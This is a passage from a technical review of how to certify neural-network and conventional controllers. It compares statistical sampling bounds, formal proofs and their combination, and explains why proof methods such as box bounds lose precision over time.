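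Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid the monotonicity assumption. They first search for a region of starting states where failures seem likely. They then draw a share α of the samples from that region and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), so an undiscovered region can no longer hide behind one enormous weight. With N runs and confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

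Z̄ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)·(1 − α)),

where Z̄ is the average weighted result and V its observed variance.

For the two-sided example, with half the draws centred at 6 and half from the real distribution, this formula gives a very different answer from the naive error bar. After 700 draws the estimate would still be about 10⁻⁹, but the guaranteed upper bound at 95% confidence would be about 2.5%. The bound is so high because 700 draws can establish little when nobody knows where the other failures are.

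Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. A million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from an ordinary count of failures. This is a real improvement, but at a failure rate far above those that aviation allows. The last term of the formula shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. With the quadrotor's α of 0.15, a bound of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take about 10 billion runs even if the other two terms were zero, compared with 3 billion for a plain test in which no run fails.

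Importance sampling can guarantee a bound on the failure probability with far fewer runs than plain simulation, but this requires knowing where all the failures are, either from the structure of the problem or from an assumption such as monotonicity. Without that knowledge, a guaranteed bound takes about as many runs as plain simulation.

### Guarantees from a finite number of samples

Several statistical methods can turn a finite sample into a guarantee that holds for any distribution. Many of these guarantees are called probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to a small permitted probability of failure ε, and "probably" to a small chance δ that the sample was misleading, so the confidence is 1 − δ. The tester does not need to know the distribution, but the samples must be drawn independently from the one the system will meet in service.

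For a fixed controller and a test without failures, the required number of runs is about ln(1/δ)/ε, which is the rule of three in general form. Estimating the failure probability to within ε by the standard Chernoff bound takes many more, namely

ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Neither number depends on the number of uncertain parameters. Chen and colleagues consider this one of the main advantages of the probabilistic approach, because many exact worst-case calculations become intractable as the number of parameters grows.

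The count rises when engineers use the samples to construct something, such as a barrier certificate, because the result may suit those particular samples by luck. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, study this problem for a system whose equations are known. They collect M disturbance samples and search for a function that meets the barrier conditions for every sampled disturbance. If the function has m adjustable coefficients and depends on them linearly, the scenario approach requires

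M ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1 − δ, a single step from any state in the certified set then stays in that set with probability at least 1 − ε. The method is named for treating each sample as a scenario the design must handle. Wu and colleagues also give a bound based on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. This bound covers more kinds of certificate, but it needs more samples, and its confidence level applies to one state at a time.

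Conformal prediction instead gives a guarantee about the next run. Suppose a tester simulates a loop 999 times and notes the largest deviation in each run. If the next run comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the largest deviation. The chance that the next run's deviation exceeds all 999 earlier ones is therefore at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution, and the runs do not have to be independent, as long as their order does not affect their joint probability.

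The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 999 runs the tester might have drawn. For the particular set drawn, there is about a 37% chance that new runs will beat the record more often than 1 time in 1,000. A tester who wants high confidence about that set needs more runs, as in a PAC guarantee.

The table compares sample sizes at 99.9% confidence, using 15 coefficients for the two methods that fit a certificate. Conformal prediction has no separate confidence level.

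| Method | What it limits to ε | Samples for ε = 1% | Samples for ε = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without failures | Failure probability of a fixed controller | 688 | 7 billion |
| Chernoff bound | Error in the estimated failure probability | 38,000 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Scenario approach | Chance of leaving the certified set in one step | 4,400 | 44 billion |
| VC dimension | The same, for one state at a time | 66,000 | 1.9 × 10¹² |
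| Conformal prediction | Chance that the next run exceeds the record | 99 | 1 billion |

These methods have become popular because they need relatively few samples at a risk of 1%. At 10⁻⁹, a guarantee that assumes nothing about the distribution needs far more, because the required number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, or with 1/ε² for the Chernoff bound.

For a controller that runs continuously, the scenario approach needs even more samples than the table shows, because its ε applies to each step. The probability of staying in the certified set for k steps is at least (1 − ε)^k. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With 15 coefficients, that takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ samples. Multiplying the per-step probabilities assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent,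 which is false for a steady wind, as it was for the held push in the one-variable loop.

Tolerating a moderate risk can greatly enlarge the region certified as safe. Wu and colleagues compared their certificates with worst-case ones, which must hold for every possible disturbance. In a system with two state variables, the worst-case method certified 45% of the safe region. The scenario approach with ε at 1% certified 65% and guaranteed a 95% chance of staying safe for five steps. In a predator-prey model, the worst-case method certified nothing, while the scenario approach with ε at 10% certified 73% of the region. For a jet engine model, neither method certified anything, even with ε at 99% in the scenario approach. Wu and colleagues had to use a certificate that averages over the disturbances, which gives a probability for the next step only.

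Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, report gains that look much larger. They start from a mathematically certified region of states for a simple linear controller. They then train a neural network, test it on random starting states, add any failures to the training set, and enlarge the region whenever a test produces no failures. The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified one for a cart and pole, and 224 times for a quadrotor.

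These ratios are less dramatic than they seem, because a modest stretch in every direction multiplies a region's volume many times over when there are several state variables. The cart and pole has four and the quadrotor twelve. In both cases the region grew by an average of about 57% per direction, close to the 40% and 60% that Lagoa and Barmish found with an accepted risk. The larger regions are also guaranteed only to have a risk of at most 1%, with 99% confidence, which 459 runs without a failure can support. The two regions belong to different controllers, so some of the difference may come from better control rather than the accepted risk.

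Curcio and colleagues then tested the controllers on real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. The quadrotor with the mathematically certified controller failed in the fan's wind, while both neural controllers completed the course. The certificate was based on a linear model with no disturbance, so the failure did not contradict the proof. The random tests had not included the fan either, and the 1% figure did not cover the neural controllers' successful flights.

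## The case for combining proof with tests

A proof rules out failures only if its assumptions hold, and confirming a very low failure rate by testing takes an enormous number of runs. Some software reliability specialists therefore want safety claims to rest on both. They express their doubt about a proof as a probability so they can combine it with test results in one calculation.

### The confidence behind a failure rate

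In the early 1990s, the British nuclear industry had to decide how far to trust the software in the main protection system of Sizewell B. This system alone was required to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted that figure. It was never clear how confident the experts were in either claim, or how confident they needed to be.

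If a system passes about 4,600 tests without a failure, we can claim with 99% confidence that its failure probability is at most 10⁻³. That leaves a 1% doubt, and the system may be worse than claimed, perhaps much worse.

Bishop and colleagues worked out what such a claim is worth once the leftover doubt is included. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and is unwilling to commit to anything more. The most pessimistic beliefs that fit this statement put the failure probability at y if the claim is true and at 1 if it is false. The expert's probability of a failure on the next demand is then at most

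(1 − x)·y + x·1 = x + y − xy.

Engineers can use this number in a larger safety calculation without overstating safety, but it can never be smaller than the doubt x. An expert who wants to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ by claiming 10⁻⁴ needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. With 99% confidence, claims of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ both support only about 10⁻².

### The probability of perfection

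In this scheme, a proof is a claim that y is zero. In 2000, Littlewood suggested asking how probable it is that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Rushby distinguishes perfection from correctness. A program is correct if it meets its specification, but perfect only if the specification is also right. For a controller with a disturbance-level guarantee, perfection also requires that real disturbances stay below the stated level and that the real plant stays within the model's uncertainty.

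A finished program is either perfect or not, so the probability that it is perfect needs interpretation. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same problem with the same methods, and taking the share that are perfect. An assessor's estimate of that share is a degree of belief based on the proof and everything else known about the project.

Rushby also lists three ways a proof can mislead. Engineers may misstate the requirements or assumptions in formal language, they may leave a gap between the design they analysed and the code that runs, or the proof program may contain a bug. Rushby considers the first the biggest danger and the third the smallest. With enough care, Rushby thinks, an assessor could put the doubt at about 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two problems and 10⁻⁵ for the third. These figures are judgements from experience rather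 than counts of failed proofs. There is also some evidence that unchecked formal statements are unreliable. Researchers used a machine to analyse a group of specifications written in Z, a formal language, and found flaws in most of them.

Suppose an engineer has proved that a flight controller always stays within its limits, and estimates a 1% chance that one of the proof's assumptions is wrong. If nothing is known about how the controller behaves in that case, the engineer has to assume it will fail. The proof alone then shows only that the failure probability is at most 10⁻², which is 10 million times the aviation figure.

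This understates the value of the proof, because the 1% limits the risk over any length of time. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare the two kinds of claim using the probability of getting through T flights without a failure,

P₀ + (1 − P₀)·(1 − q)^T,

where P₀ is the probability of perfection and q is the failure probability per flight of an imperfect program. They consider an aircraft type that makes 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. With no chance of perfection and a q of 10⁻⁷, the type has a 70% chance of never suffering the failure. For a car model that makes 3 billion trips, even a q of 10⁻⁹ leaves only a 5% chance. A probability of perfection of 99% guarantees at least a 99% chance in both cases, whatever the value of q.

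The aviation rule requires that no catastrophic failure be anticipated during the life of an aircraft type, and a 99% chance of avoiding one might satisfy it. But a high probability of perfection is believable only for some programs. Bertolino and Strigini mention very simple programs, such as one that checks a sensor reading against a threshold, and programs that engineers have proved free of one specific kind of failure. A neural network controller could qualify only through a proof of that kind.

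### What tests add

The engineer's 10⁻² assumes that the controller always fails if the proof's assumptions are wrong. More generally,

P(failure) = P(assumptions wrong) · P(failure, given assumptions wrong).

If the proof's assumptions have a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and tests show that the controller fails on at most one flight in 10,000 even when they are wrong, then the probability that the assumptions are wrong and the controller fails is at most 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per flight.

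Combining proof with tests works only if the tests can reveal failures that the proof doesn't cover. A simulator that uses the same equations as the proof and keeps disturbances below the same level cannot do this. It will produce no failures, as the proof already established, and it won't show what happens in a stronger gust or with a slower motor. The engineer needs tests on real hardware, or on a simulator that departs from the proof's assumptions in the ways the real system might.

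Even a few realistic tests can be valuable, because a system with a fault may fail often. Bertolino and Strigini cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a fault that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. The first software for the Space Shuttle had a fault that would upset the timing between its computers more than once in 100 start-ups.

Bishop and colleagues show how quickly failure-free tests can improve a claim. Before testing, an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁴ can support a claim of only about 10⁻². After 50 demands without a failure, the supported figure falls to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴. More tests can never bring it below 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the expert has stated no belief about lower values. An expert who also gives some probability to the system being perfect, meaning that it never fails, can support a lower figure.

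Take the simplest case, in which an assessor has a doubt x about perfection and no opinion about how often an imperfect system would fail. After n failure-free tests, their formula limits the probability of failure on the next demand to about

0.37·x/n

for small x. The worst possibility is an imperfect system that fails about once in n demands. A system that failed much more often would probably have failed during the tests, and one that fails much less often does little harm. With a doubt of 1%, 10,000 clean tests support 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, and 3.7 million support 10⁻⁹. An observer who starts with no preference for any failure rate would need a billion clean tests to reach the same figure.

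This is a large saving, but it depends on justifying the 99% before the tests begin. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much such prior beliefs matter. In their example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor considers all failure probabilities equally likely beforehand, 4,602 clean tests are enough. An assessor who assigns those same probabilities to three broad ranges of values, without specifying how they are spread within each range, needs 46,861. Salako and Muhammad warn that prior beliefs will strongly influence the result at ultra-high reliability. A single test failure also rules out perfection, and the assessor may then need more detailed prior beliefs to support any useful claim.

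The formulas also treat the tests as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) find that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In their model, the result of one test can affect the next. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds once succeeds in every later test, so 10,000 successes provide no more evidence than one. Something similar would happen if a tester ran a controller 10,000 times on the same calm day.

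### Two channels and a shared mistake

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, apply the idea to systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability p_A. It could be a neural network that decides when to shut down a reactor. Channel B is a much simpler program that engineers have tried to prove perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not. The system's failure probability is then at most

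p_A · p_B.

The failure rates of ordinary redundant programs cannot be multiplied this way, because the programs tend to fail on the same hard demands. Using the probability that B is imperfect, instead of its failure rate, avoids this problem. A perfect B handles every demand, and Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A's probability of failure and B's probability of imperfection are both 10⁻⁴, the system supports a claim of 10⁻⁸.

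An assessor does not know p_A and p_B exactly, however, and a single mistake could make both estimates wrong. For example, if the engineers have misunderstood what the system must do, they may prove the wrong property of B and also judge A's test results by the wrong standard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes common to both channels and assume that the system always fails if there is one. The total becomes

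C + (1 − C)·P_A·P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates if there is no such mistake. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and cautious value for C. The two-channel system then supports only about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁸. The same correction raises the flight controller's figure from 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, if one mistake could spoil both its proof and its tests.

Combining proof with tests reduces the number of tests needed, but to support a claim of 10⁻⁹, an assessor would still have to put the chance of a mistake shared by both below one in a billion. Littlewood and Rushby think that values as low as 10⁻⁷ could be plausible, but report that British assessors commonly refuse to accept any figure below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

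Newer tools have the same problem. *ScenicProver* (2025) describes a framework that combines proofs, tests and other evidence about a system's parts into one probability, assuming that all the evidence is independent. A research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), argues against collapsing proof, statistics and field observations into a single confidence score, because they differ in strength and rest on different assumptions. A figure such as 10⁻⁶ does hide that one of its factors may come from a million test runs and the other from an expert's opinion. Engineers can reduce this problem by reporting the factors separately, along with the value they assumed for C.

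### Proof for the network, probability for its surroundings

Proof and probability can also be combined earlier, in the same calculation. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) studied collision-avoidance networks like those for which Julian and Kochenderfer could no longer guarantee safety once they allowed pilots more freedom. They assigned a probability to each possible pilot response instead of guarding against every sequence of errors, however unlikely.

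In their model, the other aircraft is equally likely at each second to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. The pilot responds to advice one second late, and 20% of the time accelerates in the wrong direction. A failure means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The calculation works as follows:

1. Divide all possible situations into cells, according to the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the time left before the aircraft are close horizontally.
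2. Use a network verifier to list all the advice that the network might give anywhere in each cell.
3. Assign a failure probability of 1 to the cells that count as near collisions and 0 to all the others.
4. Update each cell with the rule below, and repeat until the values stop changing. Split cells where the result depends heavily on the exact position within the cell.

The rule for a cell c is

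P(c) = max over a of Σ p_i · max over c′ of P(c′).

Here a is any advice the network might give in the cell, p_i is the probability of the random outcome i, and c′ is any cell the aircraft could reach with that outcome. Taking the worst advice and the worst next cell can only raise the result, so P(c) is an upper bound on the probability of failure in the model.

The cells have to be small for the bound to be useful. In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1, and about 12 million gave 0.0268. The full calculation took ten days on nine processor cores and showed that, with 40 seconds to go, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0605 from any starting situation. In the worst starting situation, the other aircraft is about 660 feet below and both are descending steeply.

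The bound of 0.0605 applies to a single encounter, so it is not directly comparable with a rate per flight hour. At that probability, meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require such encounters to occur less than once in 60 million flight hours. The bound is high partly because Katz and colleagues chose a pessimistic model of the pilot and because the worst-case choices in the rule accumulate over 40 steps. They ran 1,000 random simulations from various starting points and found similar but lower probabilities, so they consider the bound tight. But 1,000 runs cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁹.

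The bound also depends on the assumed probabilities. The model draws a new pilot response every second, so a wrong move is usually followed by a right one. A pilot who has misunderstood the advice may keep going the wrong way, and the real risk could then exceed 0.0605.

Later methods have reached much lower failure probabilities on other problems. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained the kind of certificate that Kong and colleagues later used, with a guarantee that covers unlimited time. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the certificate's value must reach a million on the unsafe states, and steep functions are hard to verify. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) solved much of this problem by working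 with the logarithm, which only has to reach about 14. They consistently verified success probabilities as high as 99.9999%, or a failure probability of one in a million. For one in a billion, the logarithm would have to reach about 21.

An upper bound on the probability of failure does not show how much of that figure is real risk and how much comes from the method. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, therefore compute both lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe. They tested this on collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller. These bounds apply to the network's output for a given distribution of inputs, so an engineer would still have to analyze how the closed loop behaves over time.

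### What certifiers accept

For conventional aircraft software, regulators rely on the development checks in the standard DO-178C. It sets objectives for each software level, such as reviewing the requirements and testing the code.

| Software level | Severity of a possible failure | Associated failure rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
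| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |

It is hard to see how two extra objectives could make software a hundred times more reliable. Rushby raised this problem with the previous edition, in which the main difference between levels A and B was a more thorough test of the conditions in the code, which does not measure a failure rate. The electronic safety standard IEC 61508 has a similar gap. According to Bishop and colleagues, it requires more evidence at higher safety levels but gives no guidance on how much confidence that evidence should provide.

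Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that the extra objectives increase confidence that the software has no faults at all. On this view, the certifier relies on a probability of perfection without stating it. Flight tests provide some protection if a fault remains, but there may be only about 1,000 test flights, whereas an aircraft type may make 100 million or more flights in its lifetime.

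Rushby and colleagues argue that the certifier needs enough confidence only for the first months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If no failures occur in those months, the longer record supports the next period, when the fleet is larger. If the certifier starts out 99% confident that there are no faults, then even under the worst assumption about a possible fault, a fleet that has completed a given number of flights without a failure has at least a 99.7% chance of completing the same number again. For the observer with no prior preference, that chance was one half. The drawback is that passengers on the early flights are exposed to any fault that the checks missed. Rushby and colleagues offered this argument as an explanation of current practice and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

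British nuclear regulation calls for a combination of evidence. Its safety principles, reissued in 2006, require an independent team to check the finished software and how it was developed, and also call for an independent assessment of the test programme.

Aviation rules for machine learning are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which also respond to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that collaborate with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to the different areas of aviation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have also worked together on a process standard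 for machine learning in aircraft.

In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA says developers must show that the system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions for which they designed it. They must verify the system, test its robustness, monitor its performance, control the quality of its data, and link all of this to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA advises authorities to consider these requirements together rather than as separate checklists. A proof up to a stated disturbance level could contribute to the verification, but the declared domain would have to match the proof's assumptions. However, a network that flies an aircraft without human involvement goes beyond Levels 1 and 2.

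## Why the guaranteed level lies below the level that passes tests

The true level lies between the certified level and the tested level. From the certified level up to the true level, the controller is safe, but the proof method is too conservative to show it. From the true level up to the tested level, some disturbances make the controller fail, but the tests missed them.

A better proof method can close the first part of the gap without any change to the controller. Closing the second part requires a better search for failures, which may show that the controller needs more work. The certified and tested levels alone are not enough to determine which part is larger.

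### Splitting the gap on the cart and pole

Wang and colleagues could separate the two parts because they also designed a disturbance to do as much damage as possible. Using the impulse response of the loop's linear part, they gave every error in the measured angle its full size and the sign that moves the pole furthest at a chosen step T. If Φ[k] is the effect of an error after k steps, the sequence is

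w[t] = w_max · sign(Φ[T − t]).

The cart-pole loop tends to oscillate, so Φ changes sign over time. The designed error changes sign in step with these oscillations and excites the loop's resonance.

The designed sequence lasted 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds. One simulation fed the controller random errors for 100 seconds, then the designed sequence, then random errors again, all at a disturbance level of 5. Levels and angles are in units of 0.014 degrees.

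| Method, at disturbance level 5 | Largest angle of the pole |
|---|---|
| One million random steps | 5.2 (standard deviation 1.1) |
| Designed sequence | 31.4 |
| Proof | At most 50 |

The last figure follows from the certified level. With a state limit of 50 units, the algorithm certified disturbances up to 5.3, so at disturbance level 5, the angle cannot exceed 50.

The worst case at level 5 therefore lies between 31.4 and 50. The random test's maximum is too low by a factor of at least 6 and the proof's bound is too high by a factor of at most 1.6, so most of the gap between them comes from motion that the random tests missed. The proof's bound may be even closer to the true worst case, because the designed sequence ignores the nonlinear part of the network's output and a better attack might push the pole further.

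Suppose the state limit were 31 units. A tester applying disturbances at level 5 would see the pole use about a sixth of the permitted range and would move on to stronger disturbances. But the designed sequence shows that the true level is below 5.

Below level 1, the proof and the attack agree, so the whole gap there consists of failures that the tests missed. The two probably agree because this network responds almost linearly to very small angles, so both add up the same impulse response. At higher levels the nonlinear remainder starts to matter, and the proof includes its worst case while the attack leaves it out.

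An angle of 31.4 is about 29 standard deviations from the mean of the random test. If the random angles followed a normal distribution, the chance of such an angle at any step would be below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, and no feasible number of random runs would produce one. Missing such angles is a serious weakness of the test if an attacker can choose the errors, but their rarity is reassuring if the sensor noise is random.

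The experiment covers one small network, an exactly known linear model with no dynamic uncertainty, and an error in a single measurement. The linear model is a minor concern, because 50 units is 0.7 degrees, and at that angle the sine differs from the angle by about 0.003%. The choice of network matters more. Wang and colleagues changed the training reward to get one that stays stable in long runs, so the split may be different for a less stable controller. They expect random tests to perform even worse when several measurements contain errors, which is plausible because more random signs would have to line up, but they did not test this.

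### Random disturbances in the one-variable loop

The one-variable loop, with its limit of 10 and its true level of 0.5, shows where the missed failures come from. Suppose that a tester draws each disturbance independently and uniformly between −w_max and w_max. Each draw has a variance of w_max²/3, and its effect shrinks by a factor of 0.95 at every step. The variance of the state therefore settles at

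(w_max²/3)·(1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = (w_max²/3)/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.42·w_max².

The standard deviation is 1.85·w_max, while the worst case is 20·w_max, nearly 11 times as much. For a loop with a factor a between 0 and 1 in place of 0.95, this ratio is

√(3·(1 + a)/(1 − a)).

For a loop that retains a fraction a of its error at each step and receives independent, zero-mean, uniformly distributed disturbances, the worst-case error is 3 times the steady-state standard deviation when a = 0.5 and about 24 times when a = 0.99. A loop that recovers more slowly needs more disturbances in the same direction to reach its worst case, so random tests fall further short of it.

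In a million steps the state typically gets as far as about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, or 8.5·w_max. The test therefore passes up to a disturbance level of roughly 1.2. Running the test for longer lowers that level only slowly.

| Random steps | Typical tested level |
|---|---|
| One million | 1.2 |
| One billion | 0.97 |
| One trillion | 0.86 |

At a level of 1, twenty draws in a row from the top tenth of the range, between 0.8 and 1, are enough to push the state from zero past the limit of 10. The chance of that is 10⁻²⁰. Sixty such draws would push the state past 15, with a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰. Most failures at this level would come from less extreme sequences, because there are far more of them. The total probability of being past the limit at any given step is a few in a billion.

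A short random test can mislead even an engineer who accepts a failure risk of 10⁻⁹ per step. The failures that the million-step test misses between 0.5 and 0.97 are within that risk, as long as the disturbances are independent. But the test also passes between 0.97 and 1.2, and at 1.2 the state is past its limit in about two steps per million, which is 2,000 times the accepted risk.

### Searching for failures directly

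A tester can close most of this part of the gap by choosing different disturbances. If the tester holds each randomly drawn disturbance for 100 steps in the one-variable loop, about 1.4% of runs fail at a level of 0.51, so a few hundred runs bring the tested level close to the true one. The same test would be useless for a loop with a factor of −0.95, where a constant disturbance hardly moves the state. The tester has to know how the loop responds, as Wang and colleagues did from the impulse response, or learn it from the simulations.

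If the controller chooses among a few fixed actions, a tester can sometimes find the true level exactly by computing the smallest measurement error that would produce each possible sequence of actions. The smallest of these errors that leads to a failure is the true threshold for that starting state and length of run. This is practical for two actions and 15 steps, which give 32,768 sequences, but four actions and 50 steps give about 10³⁰, too many to check one by one.

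In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared random tests with a backward calculation for a simulated rover that drives in the dark at one metre per second. The error in its estimated position can grow by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. For each starting state on a grid, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors and recorded the smallest safety margin. The results settled after about a tenth of the runs, but the random runs still missed many unsafe states that the backward calculation found. For several of these states, the calculation also supplied an error sequence that ends in a collision. A tester could easily take settled results as a sign that the worst case has been found, when they show only that more draws of the same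 kind would change little.

Proof methods can also shorten the search. *RampoNN* (2025) describes a tool that looks for ways an attacker could cause physical damage through a machine's controller. It computes guaranteed bounds, discards the branches that cannot fail, and searches the rest. This saves time only if the bounds are tight enough to rule out a large part of the tree.

### How a proof loses precision at every step

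Verification is conservative because programs usually compute a larger set with a simple shape instead of the exact reachable set. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* notes that computing the exact set is generally intractable for a nonlinear plant with a neural network controller. A small excess at one step would do little harm by itself, but the next step starts from the enlarged set, so the excess can grow.

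Take a loop with two state variables, so that its state is a point on a plane. Each step rotates the point by 45 degrees around the origin, shrinks its distance from the origin to 0.9 of what it was, and adds a disturbance of up to w_max to each variable. A disturbance from k steps ago can contribute at most

0.9^k · (|cos(45k°)| + |sin(45k°)|) · w_max

to either variable. Added up over all past steps, this gives a true worst case of about 12·w_max. If each variable must stay within 12, the true level is therefore about 1.

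Now suppose that a program contains the state in a square box, with each variable between −r and r, and computes a new box at every step. The rotation turns the square into a diamond whose corners lie at a distance of √2·r along the axes. After the shrinking, the smallest upright box around the diamond has a half-width of 0.9·√2·r, or about 1.27·r. The program's bound follows the rule

r → 1.27·r + w_max,

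which grows without limit, although the loop itself shrinks every deviation.

| Steps | True worst case, in multiples of w_max | Bound from boxes, in multiples of w_max |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.8 | 37 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 453 |
| 50 | 11.9 | 634,000 |

Over unlimited time, the program cannot certify the loop against any disturbance, however small. This is because the corners of the new box lie outside the diamond. The loop never reaches these corners, but the program treats them as reachable and rotates them again at the next step. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

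Xie and Alanwar (2026) give the general condition in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*. If each step rotates the state by an angle θ and shrinks it by a factor λ, boxes grow without limit whenever λ·(|cos θ| + |sin θ|) is at least 1. At 45 degrees, this happens for any λ above about 0.71.

They measured the effect in neural networks that read a text word by word and update a stored state after each word. They defined looseness as the bound's sensitivity to small input errors divided by the network's own sensitivity to them. For two trained networks with rotating states, the looseness was between 5,200 and 6,200 when each rotating pair of variables was enclosed in a disk, and about 10⁶⁵ with boxes. These networks classify film reviews and are not controllers, but the arithmetic of the repeated rotation is the same.

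Disks work better than boxes because a rotated disk is still the same disk. In the example, a disk's radius settles at 14.1·w_max, which gives a certified level of 0.85, compared with zero for boxes. When a single input drives each rotating pair, Xie and Alanwar prove that disks overestimate the largest deviation by a factor of at most π/2, or about 1.57, however long the run. The engineer must know which variables rotate together to use disks. If the rotation itself is uncertain, no such fixed limit exists.

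Another remedy is to compute a new box less often. In the example, computing one every second step gives the exact answer of 12·w_max, but only because two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees, which maps a square onto itself.

Linear relaxation works for any angle because it keeps a separate term for each past disturbance. This is exact for a linear loop, but the number of terms grows with every step. As a compromise, the program can use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes built by adding up line segments, and merge terms whenever their number exceeds a fixed budget. In the experiments of Xie and Alanwar, a zonotope bound over 512 steps with a budget of 256 terms took as long to compute as 34 to 110 box bounds.

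The same trade-off affects programs that verify controllers. CORA, which uses zonotopes, proved the unicycle problem in 13 seconds, while CLIPPER, which reports its results as boxes, took 79 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difference to wrapping as the vehicle turns, which CLIPPER has to offset by splitting the problem into more parts. But CORA failed on the airplane problem, which has twelve state variables, and the attitude problem, which has six. Akinwande and colleagues attribute these failures to the computation its richer shapes require.

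Lin and colleagues measured how the loss builds up over time in a simpler version of the rover problem, with one obstacle and a small neural network controller. They compared their grid-based calculation with the established verification program NNV, which they ran with a new box at every step. For a run of half a second, the region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs, and for 2.5 seconds it was 3.2 times as large. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid-based calculation took under half a minute on one graphics card.

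The grid avoids wrapping because it stores a value for each point instead of describing a region with a simple shape. But it needed a million points for only three state variables. Tabbara and colleagues pointed out that ordinary grid solvers like this one can also label an unsafe state safe, so some of the measured difference may be error in the grid's results.

### Loose bounds and forgotten feedback

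A proof also loses precision if it doesn't account for the controller's reaction to the state. In the earlier example with a limited push, counting the linear part of the controller as part of the plant lowered the bound from 8 to the true worst case of 2. With a state limit of 2, this step also raises the certified level to the true level of 0.5. Without it, the algorithm cannot certify even the smallest disturbance, because its bound always ends up above 3.

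That correction takes almost no extra computation. It works less well for a network whose slope varies a lot, because no single linear part describes most of the network's behaviour.

Bounding a nonlinear plant involves a similar choice between a tighter bound and a faster calculation. The unicycle's equations multiply its speed by the sine or cosine of its heading. CLIPPER encloses the whole product between two flat surfaces. When Akinwande and colleagues broke the product into simple operations and bounded each one separately, the computed set at step 15 was 3.3 times smaller, but the calculation took 88 seconds instead of 12.

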